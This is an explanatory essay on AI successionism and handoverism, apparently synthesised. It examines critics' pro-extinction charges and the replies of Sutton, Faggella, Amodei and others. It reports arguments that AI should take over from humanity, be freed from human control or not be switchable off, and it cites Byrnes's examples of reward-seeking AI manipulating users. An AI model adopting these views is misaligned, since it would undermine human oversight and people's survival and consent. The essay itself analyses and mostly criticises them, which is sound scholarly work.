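# How successionists and accelerationists answer the charge of being pro-extinction

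## What the charge of being pro-extinction means and who makes it

Successionism is the view that AI taking over from humanity as the leading form of intelligence would be good, or that people should not resist it. Accelerationism is the view that people should develop AI and other technology as fast as they can. Both have supporters among AI researchers and technology founders. Some critics call these supporters "pro-extinction", meaning that they consider the end of the human species good or at least acceptable. Those who have had to answer the charge include Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who calls succession inevitable; Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who argues openly for building a "worthy successor" to humanity; and Guillaume Verdon, who co-founded the online movement effective accelerationism (e/acc) under the name Beff Jezos.

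Accelerationism and successionism overlap, but they are different positions. An accelerationist may want fast progress because it would cure diseases and make people richer, and still want people to remain in charge. A successionist may prefer to go slowly, since a successor worth having could take a long time to get right. People who hold both views usually argue from evolution. They say that life has tended towards greater intelligence and that machines will be more intelligent than people, so machines are the rightful heirs and nobody should delay them. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks attributes this argument to accelerationists in general and classes them all as successionists. This is too broad, because wanting faster chips and fewer permits doesn't commit a founder to any view on whether machines should succeed people.

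### Two senses of extinction

Much of the dispute depends on what "extinction" means. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of thinking about human extinction, distinguishes two meanings. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and for good. Final extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* also leaves no successor, such as a genetically altered descendant or a superintelligent AI. Writers on the subject call such successors "posthumans". Terminal extinction can therefore happen without final extinction if *Homo sapiens* leaves posthumans behind.

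Suppose that over the next two centuries people build AIs that come to run everything, human births dwindle, and the last human dies. The AIs go on to do physics, settle other planets and enjoy themselves. *Homo sapiens* has undergone terminal extinction, but not final extinction, because the AIs are its successors. Someone who minds only final extinction would count this as a success. The same person could sincerely say that human extinction would be a tragedy, and could work hard to prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone next year, since that would leave no successors.

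Torres accuses Silicon Valley's thinkers of exploiting the ambiguity. When they say humanity must avoid extinction, listeners think they mean the end of the species, but according to Torres they mean the end of the species without successors. It is hard to prove bad faith from the words alone, but some people in the field certainly knew the difference. Hendrycks reports that the Future of Humanity Institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's now-closed research centre, sometimes distinguished "x-risk" from "hx-risk". The first term covered threats to Earth-originating intelligent life, including AIs, and the second covered threats to humans in particular. A future in which humans die out and blissful AIs populate the cosmos would be a disaster in terms of hx-risk but nearly harmless in terms of x-risk.

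Some pro-extinctionists want final extinction, in which humanity dies out and leaves no successors. Efilists, who take their name from "life" spelled backwards, want all sentient life to end because it suffers, and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants people to die out for the sake of the biosphere. Successionists would regard an empty world as a catastrophe, but some of them would welcome terminal extinction, the end of the human species, if it left good successors. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that "we should engineer our extinction" so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives.

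### How far the label stretches

Torres extends the charge beyond people like Shiller. The journalist Sigal Samuel, writing in Vox, defined AI successionists as people who see AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand it the world even if humanity went extinct. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term covers only one faction, so a larger one goes unnoticed. Many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism because they want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers, rather than be displaced by machines built from scratch. Torres counts many of them as pro-extinctionists too, and places them in what Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call the TESCREAL movement, a bundle of ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism.

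Torres grants that a person can want posthumans to exist without wanting them to replace us, which Torres calls the coexistence view. But Torres's argument depends on a prediction that once posthumans run the world, ordinary humans would not last long, because they would be useless to the posthumans while consuming resources that could be put to "better" purposes. On this reasoning, even indifference to our species' survival, which Torres calls "extinction neutralism", amounts in practice to wanting it gone. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that people must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out.

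Even if a plan would end in human extinction, it does not follow that its backers favour extinction if they sincerely expect humans to survive. The prediction that humans would die out is also less certain than Torres allows. It assumes that posthumans would value humans only for their usefulness, but many of the people Torres has in mind hope to build AI that cares about humans for their own sake. Keeping humans alive might also take very few resources. In a paper that Hendrycks discusses, Bostrom and Carl Shulman describe a compromise in which AIs with an enormous capacity for wellbeing take 99.99% of all resources and humans keep the remaining 0.01%. Hendrycks likens the human share to a terrarium, which may be a poor future for humans but would not be extinction.

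A simpler objection is that the beliefs of some members of a movement need not be those of the movement as a whole. Torres has made claims about what transhumanists in general would say while relying on a couple of texts by Bostrom, and has applied the phrase "digital eugenics" to a paper that considers silicon successors only for a humanity already facing certain extinction. The pro-extinction label is based on Shiller's own sentence in his case. The longtermist philosopher Toby Ord has written that fulfilling our potential would probably transform us into something "beyond the humanity of today", and applying the label to him depends on what Torres thinks would happen after that transformation.

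Torres thinks the end of our species need not be bad if everyone freely chose to have no children and humanity faded away, but that an extinction involving suffering or killing would be very bad. In the Truthdig essay, Torres also says that our species should survive and flourish. Torres can therefore accept terminal extinction through voluntary childlessness without wanting it to happen, whereas Shiller recommends engineering our extinction.

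### From extinction to handover

In September 2026 Hendrycks turned the charge mainly against total utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever one produces the greatest sum of wellbeing, no matter whose. If AIs turn out to be sentient and can feel far more pleasure than people, on less energy and in much greater numbers, the theory implies that resources should go to the AIs and that spending them on people is a waste. Critics of utilitarianism have long objected that it would give everything to a "utility monster", an imaginary being that converts resources into pleasure extremely efficiently. Hendrycks worries that somebody may now build one. Utilitarians can answer that an upsetting conclusion does not refute a theory, since impartial concern for others would have upset slave owners too.

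Hendrycks thinks that utilitarians matter more than accelerationists, because the AI industry has more of them and they sound kinder. He relies on estimates from Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, who thinks that roughly one in ten AI professionals could accept the end of humanity because they think AI will be morally superior to us, and one in twenty because they think AI will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks offers no survey to support these estimates. His evidence about named people at AI companies is even weaker. Much of it is about who lived with or married whom in the circles around effective altruism, a movement devoted to working out how to do the most good. The most explicit arguments he quotes for letting AI take charge come from people connected with Forethought, a think tank.

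He also concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction. He accuses them instead of being willing to risk it if the alternative were giving up an enormous amount of AI wellbeing. That is a different but serious accusation, and a person can't answer it just by saying they want humans to survive.

The AI researcher David Krueger made a version of the charge to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he said that some people in the industry "want to see humanity replaced by AI". He also cited more ordinary motives, such as money and the belief that somebody else will build the technology anyway.

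In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) distinguishes successionism from "handoverism", two views that other critics tend to blur. During three weeks in San Francisco, she overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place, but she judged that successionism was not a common position. She was more alarmed by handoverism, the view that humanity should survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI. An employee of a big AI lab told her that he did not prefer this outcome but thought it unavoidable after superintelligence, and much better than everyone dying. The blogger Scott Alexander sounded more willing, writing that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction, and humanity's.

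Handover involves neither kind of extinction. Teslo objects to it on grounds of consent, because she finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world or when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

Amodei faced this complaint two weeks later. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that many inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. She quoted Amodei's remark in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical and safety-critical cases, and cited a 2024 essay in which he sketched a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources. She also cited an old Anthropic slide that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". She noted that Amodei had also spoken of "many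 cases where we do want to stay in charge", even where humans would decide worse.

Amodei replied the same day on X. He wrote that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". He thought neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he complained that the report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Axios stood by its report.

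The distinction between governing and doing a task is real, and it handles the case of the self-driving car. It works less well for AI systems that decide who gets what in an economy, though Amodei had offered that only as one possibility and had said the distribution could derive from human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his previous remarks on the topic and instead pointed to the need for democratic governance of AI, which he called a "constant theme" of his essays. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, found this hard to reconcile with Anthropic's business, since nobody had voted for a project to replace people with machines.

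Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He adds that the view is mainstream among effective altruists, who have considerable influence at the company. A day earlier, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, had compared the denial with Amodei's other public statements and found them consistent. Mowshowitz has the better evidence about what Amodei professes, since his colleagues' statements are evidence of their own views. But Mowshowitz also criticizes the companies, writing that most of them know people do not want handover and that they have no better plan. Even a sincere disavowal cannot settle whether their work will lead to handover.

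*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC survey from October 2026 in which about 8 in 10 US adults said it was extremely or very important that the government ensure AI stays under human control. The finding concerns human control in general, so respondents may not have had a benevolent AI ruler in mind. In a more relevant poll, Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that they did not find those visions desirable. By contrast, Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, a figure Williams cites.

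Because opinion is so divided, anyone who favours succession has a reason to keep quiet or choose their audience. According to AI Frontiers, Michael Druggan, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted accelerationist opinions on X and soon afterwards announced that he no longer worked there because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy".

### Five kinds of reply

People who face the charge tend to answer it in one or more of five ways. The five categories are our own.

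- Acceptance: the person grants the charge and defends the view, as Shiller does.
- Conditional acceptance: the person grants that human extinction would be acceptable if some condition held, for instance that something better took our place.
- Redescription: the person keeps the view but calls the outcome something else, such as evolution or parenthood. The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, whom Teslo quotes, casts humanity's displacement as the fulfilment of its purpose, with humans as "an intermediary step".
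- Denial: the person replies that the critic has misstated the view. Most of Amodei's post was denial.
- Counter-charge: the person accuses the critics in turn, perhaps of bias in favour of their own species, of fearmongering or of wanting central control.

The same five questions apply to Sutton, Faggella, and Verdon and the other accelerationists. What exactly was the charge? Did the critic make it in person, in print or in a post? What did the person reply, in their own words? Does the person give different audiences the same reply? What does the reply leave unanswered?

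## Richard Sutton: succession as inevitable, and not sought as extinction

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. He won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, and is still trying to build the kind of mind he expects to take over. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces him as a co-founder of Oak Lab, which aims to build a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts.

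### The statements that drew the charge

In a 2015 talk, Sutton asked his audience to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills everyone, and then asked whether it would be "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". In his July 2023 keynote, "AI Succession", he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". The journalist Garrison Lovely quoted both talks together in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* in January 2024. Sutton has also asked on X why the smartest should not become powerful. In another post, he predicted that digital superintelligence would be the greatest intellectual achievement of all time, with a significance beyond humanity and beyond good and bad (quoted in the article's Swedish translation, Lovely 2024, *Kan mänskligheten överleva AI?*).

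Sutton sounded gentler in his undated slides *Creating Human-level AI*. He probably made them before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best human players in 2016, because he projected in them that a computer would become world champion at Go in 2025. He called sharing power between people and AIs "the hard problem". He thought that forcing AIs to work against their will would be wrong and would backfire: "If we make super-intelligent slaves, then we will have super-intelligent adversaries." He wanted social, legal and political mechanisms that would let people and AIs compete and cooperate peacefully. He also told his audience to lose their "sense of entitlement", because conventional humans would inevitably matter less.

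He said much the same in Toronto in June 2023, about two weeks before the "AI Succession" keynote. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton suggested treating some AIs more like citizens than tools, except for systems such as self-driving cars. His fellow panellist Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, said there are virtually no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed with him that people should stop thinking in terms of dominance. Someone who heard only this session would have little reason to call Sutton pro-extinction.

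Agüera y Arcas's history is doubtful, however. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio pointed out to Lovely that humanity has wiped out hundreds of other species, largely by accident, and he fears we could be next. Bengio accused Sutton and the Google co-founder Larry Page, who holds a similar view, of wanting to gamble with humanity's future. He thought it should be a crime to try to build AI systems with built-in self-interest that could overpower people.

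When Lovely also asked Sutton about extinction, he told Jacobin, "Biological extinction, that's not the point." He said the light of humanity, meaning our understanding, intelligence and perhaps consciousness, "can go on without meat humans". In Torres's terms, Sutton could accept terminal extinction because he did not expect final extinction to come with it.

This reply concedes most of the charge. It also depends on whether the AIs would be conscious. A machine might continue our physics and mathematics without feeling anything, which would preserve our understanding but not our consciousness. Sutton mentioned consciousness only with an "if you will", so it is unclear whether he would consider that future a success or a disaster.

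### A denial, and how it could be sincere

By April 2025, Sutton had said that he was not "arguing in favor of human extinction". In *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) quoted this denial and remarked that it sounded odd from someone who also described human extinction as a likely part of the future he hoped for. But Byrnes did not think Sutton was lying. He suggested that Sutton might believe the only two options are fast AI development and permanent global control, and might prefer the first even though he sees extinction as one of its downsides.

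Some made-up scores show how this could work. The third row is an option that Sutton, on this reading, leaves out.

| Option | Progress | Freedom | Human survival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI, after which humans die out | +10 | 0 | −4 | +6 |
| Permanent global control of AI | +2 | −5 | 0 | −3 |
| AI that treats humans well | +9 | −1 | 0 | +8 |

Someone with these scores prefers fast AI, at 6, to global control, at −3. Extinction lowers the total by four points, so this person would be glad if humans survived and can truthfully deny arguing for extinction. Byrnes concludes that it would be inaccurate to call Sutton "omnicidal per se".

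But the same person would choose global control instead only if they counted extinction as a loss of more than 13 points. Sutton's denial implies that he sees extinction as a loss, but we can't tell from it how large a loss. A person could sincerely make the same denial while giving human survival very little weight.

Byrnes's main objection is that the choice between the first two rows is "an outrageously false dichotomy", because people could also try to build AIs that want to treat humans well, which beats both options by these scores. Sutton had complained in a talk about people who worry about AIs and treat them as "the other". Byrnes replied that Native Americans would have been right to worry about the Europeans, who could have traded with them but often found it more profitable to kill or enslave them and take their land. By contrast, working-age adults could kill their pets and retired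 parents and take their things, but they don't, because they like having them around. Whether humans survive alongside much more capable AIs would therefore depend largely on what the AIs want.

The third option may be very hard to achieve. In a paper, Sutton and David Silver, another leading reinforcement learning researcher, propose training AIs on rewards drawn from the real world, such as measures of a user's health. In response, Byrnes argues that an AI rewarded for improving someone's fitness might force that person to do endless cardio. If the AI were rewarded for the user's approval instead, it might manipulate the user into approving. He thinks a solution probably exists but that nobody has found it yet.

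Sutton could therefore say that he leaves out the third option because he doubts that anyone can make it work, which would be a reasonable doubt. But if his doubt is that nobody yet knows how, it is also a reason to spend longer on the problem before building the AIs, and Sutton tends to treat such a delay as a form of control.

### Fear and control

At a conference in Edmonton in May 2025, Sutton warned against "centralized control of AI". His examples were calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power (Hemmadi, 2025, *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*). He thought fear drove all of these, and compared them to tariffs and restrictions on speech. He wanted "decentralized co-operation" instead, with each researcher pursuing their own goals.

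These examples may explain why Sutton seems to see only two options. If a safety requirement counts as centralized control, almost any cautious policy belongs in the second row of the table. But a law that makes a company test its model before release is much weaker than permanent global control. Countries require tests of new medicines, yet independent laboratories still pursue their own goals.

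In September, Sutton told a conference in Shanghai that the fear of AI is overblown and that some of the people and organizations who spread it do so because they gain from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Some people surely do gain money or attention from warning about AI, and others gain from building it, including Sutton if Oak Lab succeeds. Neither is evidence of whether AI is likely to kill anyone, and Bengio's worry about other species would be just as sound or unsound if he profited from it.

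Sutton has repeated this message to different audiences. He told the Shanghai conference that people should embrace AI "with courage, pride and a sense of adventure". In his abstract for *The future of AI*, a 2026 talk to scientists and mathematicians at UCLA, he uses almost the same words and again warns against centralized control based on fear or safety.

### The four-step argument

Sutton explained why he expects succession in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*. His argument has four steps:

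1. No government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. He told Patel that the four steps "seem clear and sure to happen".

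Sutton used to be less sure. In his old slides, he put the chance of human-level AI ever arriving at about 90%, partly because humanity might destroy itself first. That limited the chance of succession to about 90% as well, even if the other steps were certain. Ten years of progress in AI have made the second and third steps much easier to believe, but have done less to support the other two.

The first step describes the world accurately, but it doesn't rule out cooperation on a particular danger. Governments with no shared view of how to run the world still agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be harder to restrain, because it is far more valuable than those chemicals and a country that cheated might gain a great deal. A lasting agreement may therefore be unlikely, but it isn't impossible. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the interview,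 saying we should not assume humans will always be unable to coordinate.

Sutton's warnings about control also fit awkwardly with the first step. There is little need to campaign against worldwide control of AI unless somebody could impose it, and if somebody could, succession is not inevitable. He could answer that attempts at control would eventually fail but do a lot of damage first, as the prohibition of alcohol did. That would be consistent, but "we should not resist succession" would then be a claim about the harm done by resisting rather than about what a good future looks like.

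The fourth step, that intelligence brings power, holds more reliably between species than between people. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, but presidents are rarely the cleverest people in their countries, and the physicists who designed the atomic bomb did not get to decide where to drop it. Sutton can reply that a superintelligence would differ from us much more than a physicist differs from a president. Even so, gaining power is different from killing those who have less of it. To conclude from the four steps that humans will go extinct, one would need another premise about what the AIs would want or what they would do with the resources that humans need.

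### Augmented humans

The conclusion covers two futures. In one, AIs run the world and humans may or may not still exist. In the other, people use AI to enhance their own minds and keep running the world themselves. Someone could be 95% sure that one of the two will happen while giving the first only a 50% chance, so Sutton's confidence in succession does not imply equal confidence that machines will take over.

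Including augmented humans also makes the prediction harder to get wrong. It then covers a range of futures, and the pro-extinction charge fits only some of them. If a person with a brain implant counts as a successor, succession might involve no deaths and no break in the human family. If "augmented" means an uploaded mind with no body, *Homo sapiens* could disappear even though everyone had chosen to change. Sutton wondered aloud to Patel whether *Homo sapiens* might give rise to a new group of people as Neanderthals gave rise to us. In fact, Neanderthals were mostly our cousins, and they died out.

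### Why welcome it?

Patel accepted all four steps and still wanted to change the course of AI so that it would be good for humans. He was right that these positions are compatible. Everyone will die eventually, but that gives nobody a reason to look forward to death or to stop seeing doctors. If succession is inevitable, people have more reason to care about which kind they get.

Sutton also welcomes succession because he thinks building an intelligent machine would be the triumph of people's efforts, over thousands of years, to understand their own minds. He also asks people to take "the point of view of the universe". Living things replicate without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. He regards this as one of the great transitions in cosmic history, comparable to the formation of stars or the beginning of life, and says we should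 be proud to bring it about. He says it is "our choice" whether we see AIs as our offspring or as strangers who horrify us, though he finds it puzzling that anyone could choose such a strong feeling.

An enormous transition can still be terrible for those who live through it. Patel noted that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were family. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over who controls nation states or atomic bombs, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present situation is "pretty bad". Patel replied that someone in Russia before the revolution could have been right that the tsar was governing badly and still have wanted to know what would replace him.

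When pressed, Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good. This supports Mowshowitz's reading that Sutton wants people to think carefully about which futures they are steering towards and to choose good ones over bad ones. But when Patel proposed giving AIs good values, as parents try to do for their children, Sutton balked and asked whether there are any universal values that we can all agree on. Parents who disagree about religion and politics can still teach their children not to murder people, even if there are no universal values.

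### Change that people agree to

Near the end of the interview, Sutton said that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". He called this "a very important point".

Voluntary change is hard to reconcile with not resisting succession, because people must be able to refuse a change if it is voluntary. Perhaps Sutton means that individuals should be free to refuse a brain implant or a mind upload. That is compatible with succession, but it offers little protection to someone who refuses if superintelligent AIs then control the land, energy and food supply. If he means that humanity as a whole should be free to refuse, people would need a way to enforce the refusal, such as an international agreement to stop building these systems. Sutton would call that centralized control. He objects to governments imposing a pause on AI developers, but he has not explained how the developers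 could avoid imposing succession on everyone else.

Sutton's comparison of AIs with children has a related problem. In a Wall Street Journal essay of 4 October 2025, David A. Price reported Sutton asking whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. The obvious answer is no, because it would kill the child. An AI's operators, however, could save it and restart it later. Parents also have other ways to restrain children, who are smaller and weaker than they are for years, and laws and police can restrain them once they grow up. A superintelligent AI might never pass through a comparable stage, so people have more reason to want a button that turns it off.

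Price also asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton replied, as quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, that if humans really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could", then "I think it would be OK".

This is a conditional yes, and Sutton did not say that humans are holding the universe back or that he expects them to. But the condition could be met without the consent of the people who would die. His answer also doesn't specify who would decide whether it had been met. If the AIs decided, they would be judging their own case, and if humans decided, most would presumably choose to stay alive.

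Sutton's replies include four of the five kinds. His remarks to Lovely about "meat humans" and to Patel about offspring are redescription, and his statement that he is not arguing in favor of human extinction is a denial. He made counter-charges in Edmonton and Shanghai. His answer to Price was conditional acceptance, in that he would accept even the killing of humanity if it made for a better universe. The interviews give no sign that he wants humans gone. His answer to Lovely showed that he wants to preserve understanding and intelligence, in whatever body.

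## Daniel Faggella: open defence of a worthy successor

Sutton thinks people can't stop succession and shouldn't try, but Daniel Faggella thinks they still have some say over what succeeds them, and he wants them to accept only a worthy successor. He runs Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, a market research company, and he hosts a podcast and organizes symposiums about what should come after humanity.

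### What makes a successor worthy

Faggella defines a worthy successor as an AI so capable and valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He has also described it as having "more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value than all of humanity".

The word in brackets suggests that moral value follows from the other qualities. Faggella calls these powers "potentia", a term he borrows from the philosopher Baruch Spinoza. It covers everything that helps living things survive and act on the world, such as a turtle's shell, an eagle's eyesight or human language. Evolution has been adding to these powers for billions of years, and Faggella wants them to keep growing after humans have reached their limits.

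But survival alone is a poor guide to moral value. Bacteria have outlasted almost everything else on Earth, but nobody argues that they should take over from humans. An AI might survive far better than people and feel nothing, in which case nothing could go well or badly for it. Faggella therefore says the successor must be conscious and able to maintain itself and keep developing new powers. He calls this second trait autopoiesis, a biologists' term for self-making.

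Many AI takeovers would fail this test. An unconscious AI that killed everyone and filled the galaxy with factories would be about the worst outcome possible. A conscious AI that spent eternity repeating one pleasant experience would fail too, because it would have stopped developing. Wright (2026) interviewed Faggella in *AI After Us*, and they discussed the two traits and which succession scenarios to avoid.

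It is hard to know whether an AI is conscious. Scientists have no agreed test, and chatbots learn from human writing, so they can describe feelings fluently whether or not they have any. On Faggella's podcast, *The Trajectory*, the episode with the astronomer Martin Rees is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", and the one with the philosopher Susan Schneider is titled "Intelligence Is Everywhere, Consciousness Maybe Not". If Schneider's title is right, an AI could be intelligent and still not meet the condition in Rees's title.

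### The flame and the torch

At a symposium in New York in September 2025, Faggella explained why he rejects permanent human rule. Sigal Samuel attended and described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He suggested that the flame may be the most precious thing in the universe, but that humans may not be the best at carrying it. If AI could carry it much further, and have experiences of bliss that people can't imagine, he suggested that we should let it.

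He told the audience that it would be silly to try to preserve the human species as it is. They could "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes", or they could "ask the cosmic questions". (People have 23 pairs.)

"Eternally" makes the first option sound worse than it is, because hardly anyone expects humans to rule in their present form forever. In about a billion years the Sun will probably have made the Earth too hot for people, and our descendants may have changed beyond recognition long before then. As with Sutton's argument from inevitability, someone can accept this and still oppose handing power to an AI in 2040.

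Faggella has also made criticism easier by titling an essay "Rightful Misanthropy". His argument about the torch makes people's claim to the future depend on how well they carry something else. Someone can accept that and still be fond of people, but those who think their children matter for their own sake will object to it, however fondly Faggella puts it.

### The mansion in San Francisco

Three months before the New York event, Faggella held a symposium on the "posthuman transition" at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*, which draws on a Wired report, quotes his LinkedIn boast that the guests included founders of AI companies valued at $100 million to $5 billion. He also claimed that "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) attended.

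About 100 people came, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* in Today's General Counsel. Ginevra Davis, the essayist who had called humans an intermediary step, argued that trying to write human values into AI may be futile. She instead proposed "cosmic alignment", which would mean designing AI to pursue values beyond our present understanding.

It is hard to see how anyone could check whether such an AI was working. If it announced that it had discovered a deeper value than any we know, and that this value required paving over the Amazon, that might be a moral discovery or a software fault. People couldn't tell which if the value really were beyond their understanding.

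The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson was more cautious, warning that people who build AI without understanding consciousness may be making things they can't control or trust. This is a serious problem for Davis's proposal and also for Faggella's, since Faggella wants a conscious successor. Faggella closed the day by urging the guests to embrace "axiological cosmism". Axiology is the study of value, and cosmism here means looking for value in the universe at large, beyond what suits humans.

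Faggella told Wired that he organized the event because the big labs know AGI is likely to end humanity but "don't talk about it because the incentives don't permit it". According to El Cronista's *El día después de la humanidad*, the remark suggested a worrying gap between what technology executives know privately and what they say publicly.

Faggella's remark is wrong as a claim that the labs don't discuss the danger. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the labs describe AI ending humanity as something they are working to prevent. Faggella has a stronger case if he means that people at the labs can't safely say that such an end might be acceptable. Michael Druggan, for example, left xAI after his posts on AI philosophy.

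### A congressman in the room

Faggella's events are less open than you might expect from his complaint about the labs. The New York symposium was by invitation only, and Samuel could attend only if she agreed not to name anyone she quoted except the keynote speakers. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape the US government's AI policy. Samuel concluded that successionism is "not a fringe view". The guest list is weak evidence for this, because people, including Samuel, go to hear views they don't hold.

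Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who runs an organization that campaigns for AI safeguards, certainly didn't hold those views. He told the audience that he wanted AI to help humans flourish, and said, "There is an option out there where AI is just a tool for us."

Faggella called him "a brave man for entering this room" and added that it was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. The remark was friendly and probably true, but it raises a difficulty for Faggella, who defines a worthy successor as one that people would *gladly* allow to take over. If few people outside that room would be glad, either most people have to change their minds before the handover or their gladness isn't required.

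He might say that they would be glad if they understood how good the successor was. Perhaps some would, but others could understand this and still not want to be replaced, just as people often know that somebody else could make better use of their house and still don't want to move out.

The audience applauded Faggella's talk loudly, and afterwards a couple of dozen of them went for drinks on a hotel balcony. A biologist there told Samuel that people should ask AI how best to merge with it and then "take it off the leash", so that it could direct its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of humans to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said that "on the cosmic level" he would be okay with none making it, because AI has learned from human text and so the human spirit would live on in some sense.

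The researcher required far less of a successor than Faggella does. Every large chatbot has learned from human text, so by the researcher's reasoning the successor could already be here. It wouldn't have to be conscious, or better than us at anything in particular. Someone who shares Faggella's enthusiasm for succession may therefore not share his conditions, and his symposiums bring such people together.

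### What he says to the charge

Critics accuse Faggella of thinking that humans should accept their own extinction if something more valuable takes their place. Samuel made this charge in print after listening to him in person, and Torres's label "pro-extinctionist" covers the same view. Unlike Sutton, who once denied arguing for human extinction, Faggella usually defends the view itself. He mostly accepts extinction on that condition, though his talk of flames and torches also partly redescribes it.

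His condition is also more definite than Sutton's vague talk of humans holding the universe back, because Faggella names traits that an AI would need to have. A critic can ask whether a given AI has them, and Faggella would have to oppose handing over to one that didn't.

He also takes much the same message to very different audiences. On TechTarget's podcast *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he described his idea of a worthy successor and spoke about keeping the torch of life alive to people who mostly follow technology for work. He also discussed the worthy successor idea in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024). The institute had organized the best-known open letter calling for a pause in AI development a year earlier, so it was an unfriendly place to recommend replacing humanity.

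He also invites his opponents onto his podcast, The Trajectory. Guests have included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Connor Leahy, whose episode was about "slamming the brakes" on the AGI arms race. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns against building superintelligence, discussed a "human-first" future. Hendrycks, who later called accelerationists successionists, was a guest in 2024. The AI researcher Dileep George made Carson's case more than a year before Carson did, in an episode called "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor".

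Faggella doesn't hide his view from people who would hate it. His candour lets critics argue with what he says instead of guessing what he secretly thinks, though it doesn't make the view any better.

### The case for waiting

Faggella wants to delay the handover until an AI is worthy of it. He therefore disagrees with e/acc, which opposes most regulation of AI, and shares some aims with people who want AI restricted. A company racing its rivals has little reason to find out whether its product is conscious, and an unconscious successor would put out the flame for good. This gives him his own reasons to want governments to cooperate and the race to slow. His podcast has a series on governing AGI and another on relations between the United States and China.

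His public remarks on regulation can be less specific. He told TechTarget something almost anyone would agree with, that there should be the right amount of it.

A made-up example shows how strong his reasons for waiting are. Suppose conscious life could last another billion years, and experts are 90% sure a certain AI would be a worthy successor. Handing over to it now would carry a 10% chance of losing nearly all of that future, leaving about 900 million good years on average. Suppose further research would make the experts 99% sure. Even if the years spent on research counted for nothing, it would be worth waiting up to 90 million years, because 99% of the remaining 910 million is still about 900 million.

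But the same reasoning would favour handing over at once if there were more than about a 9% chance that humans would destroy themselves during the research and leave no successor. Someone who thinks nuclear war or an engineered plague is likely this century could therefore accept everything Faggella says about worthiness and still want to hand over quickly.

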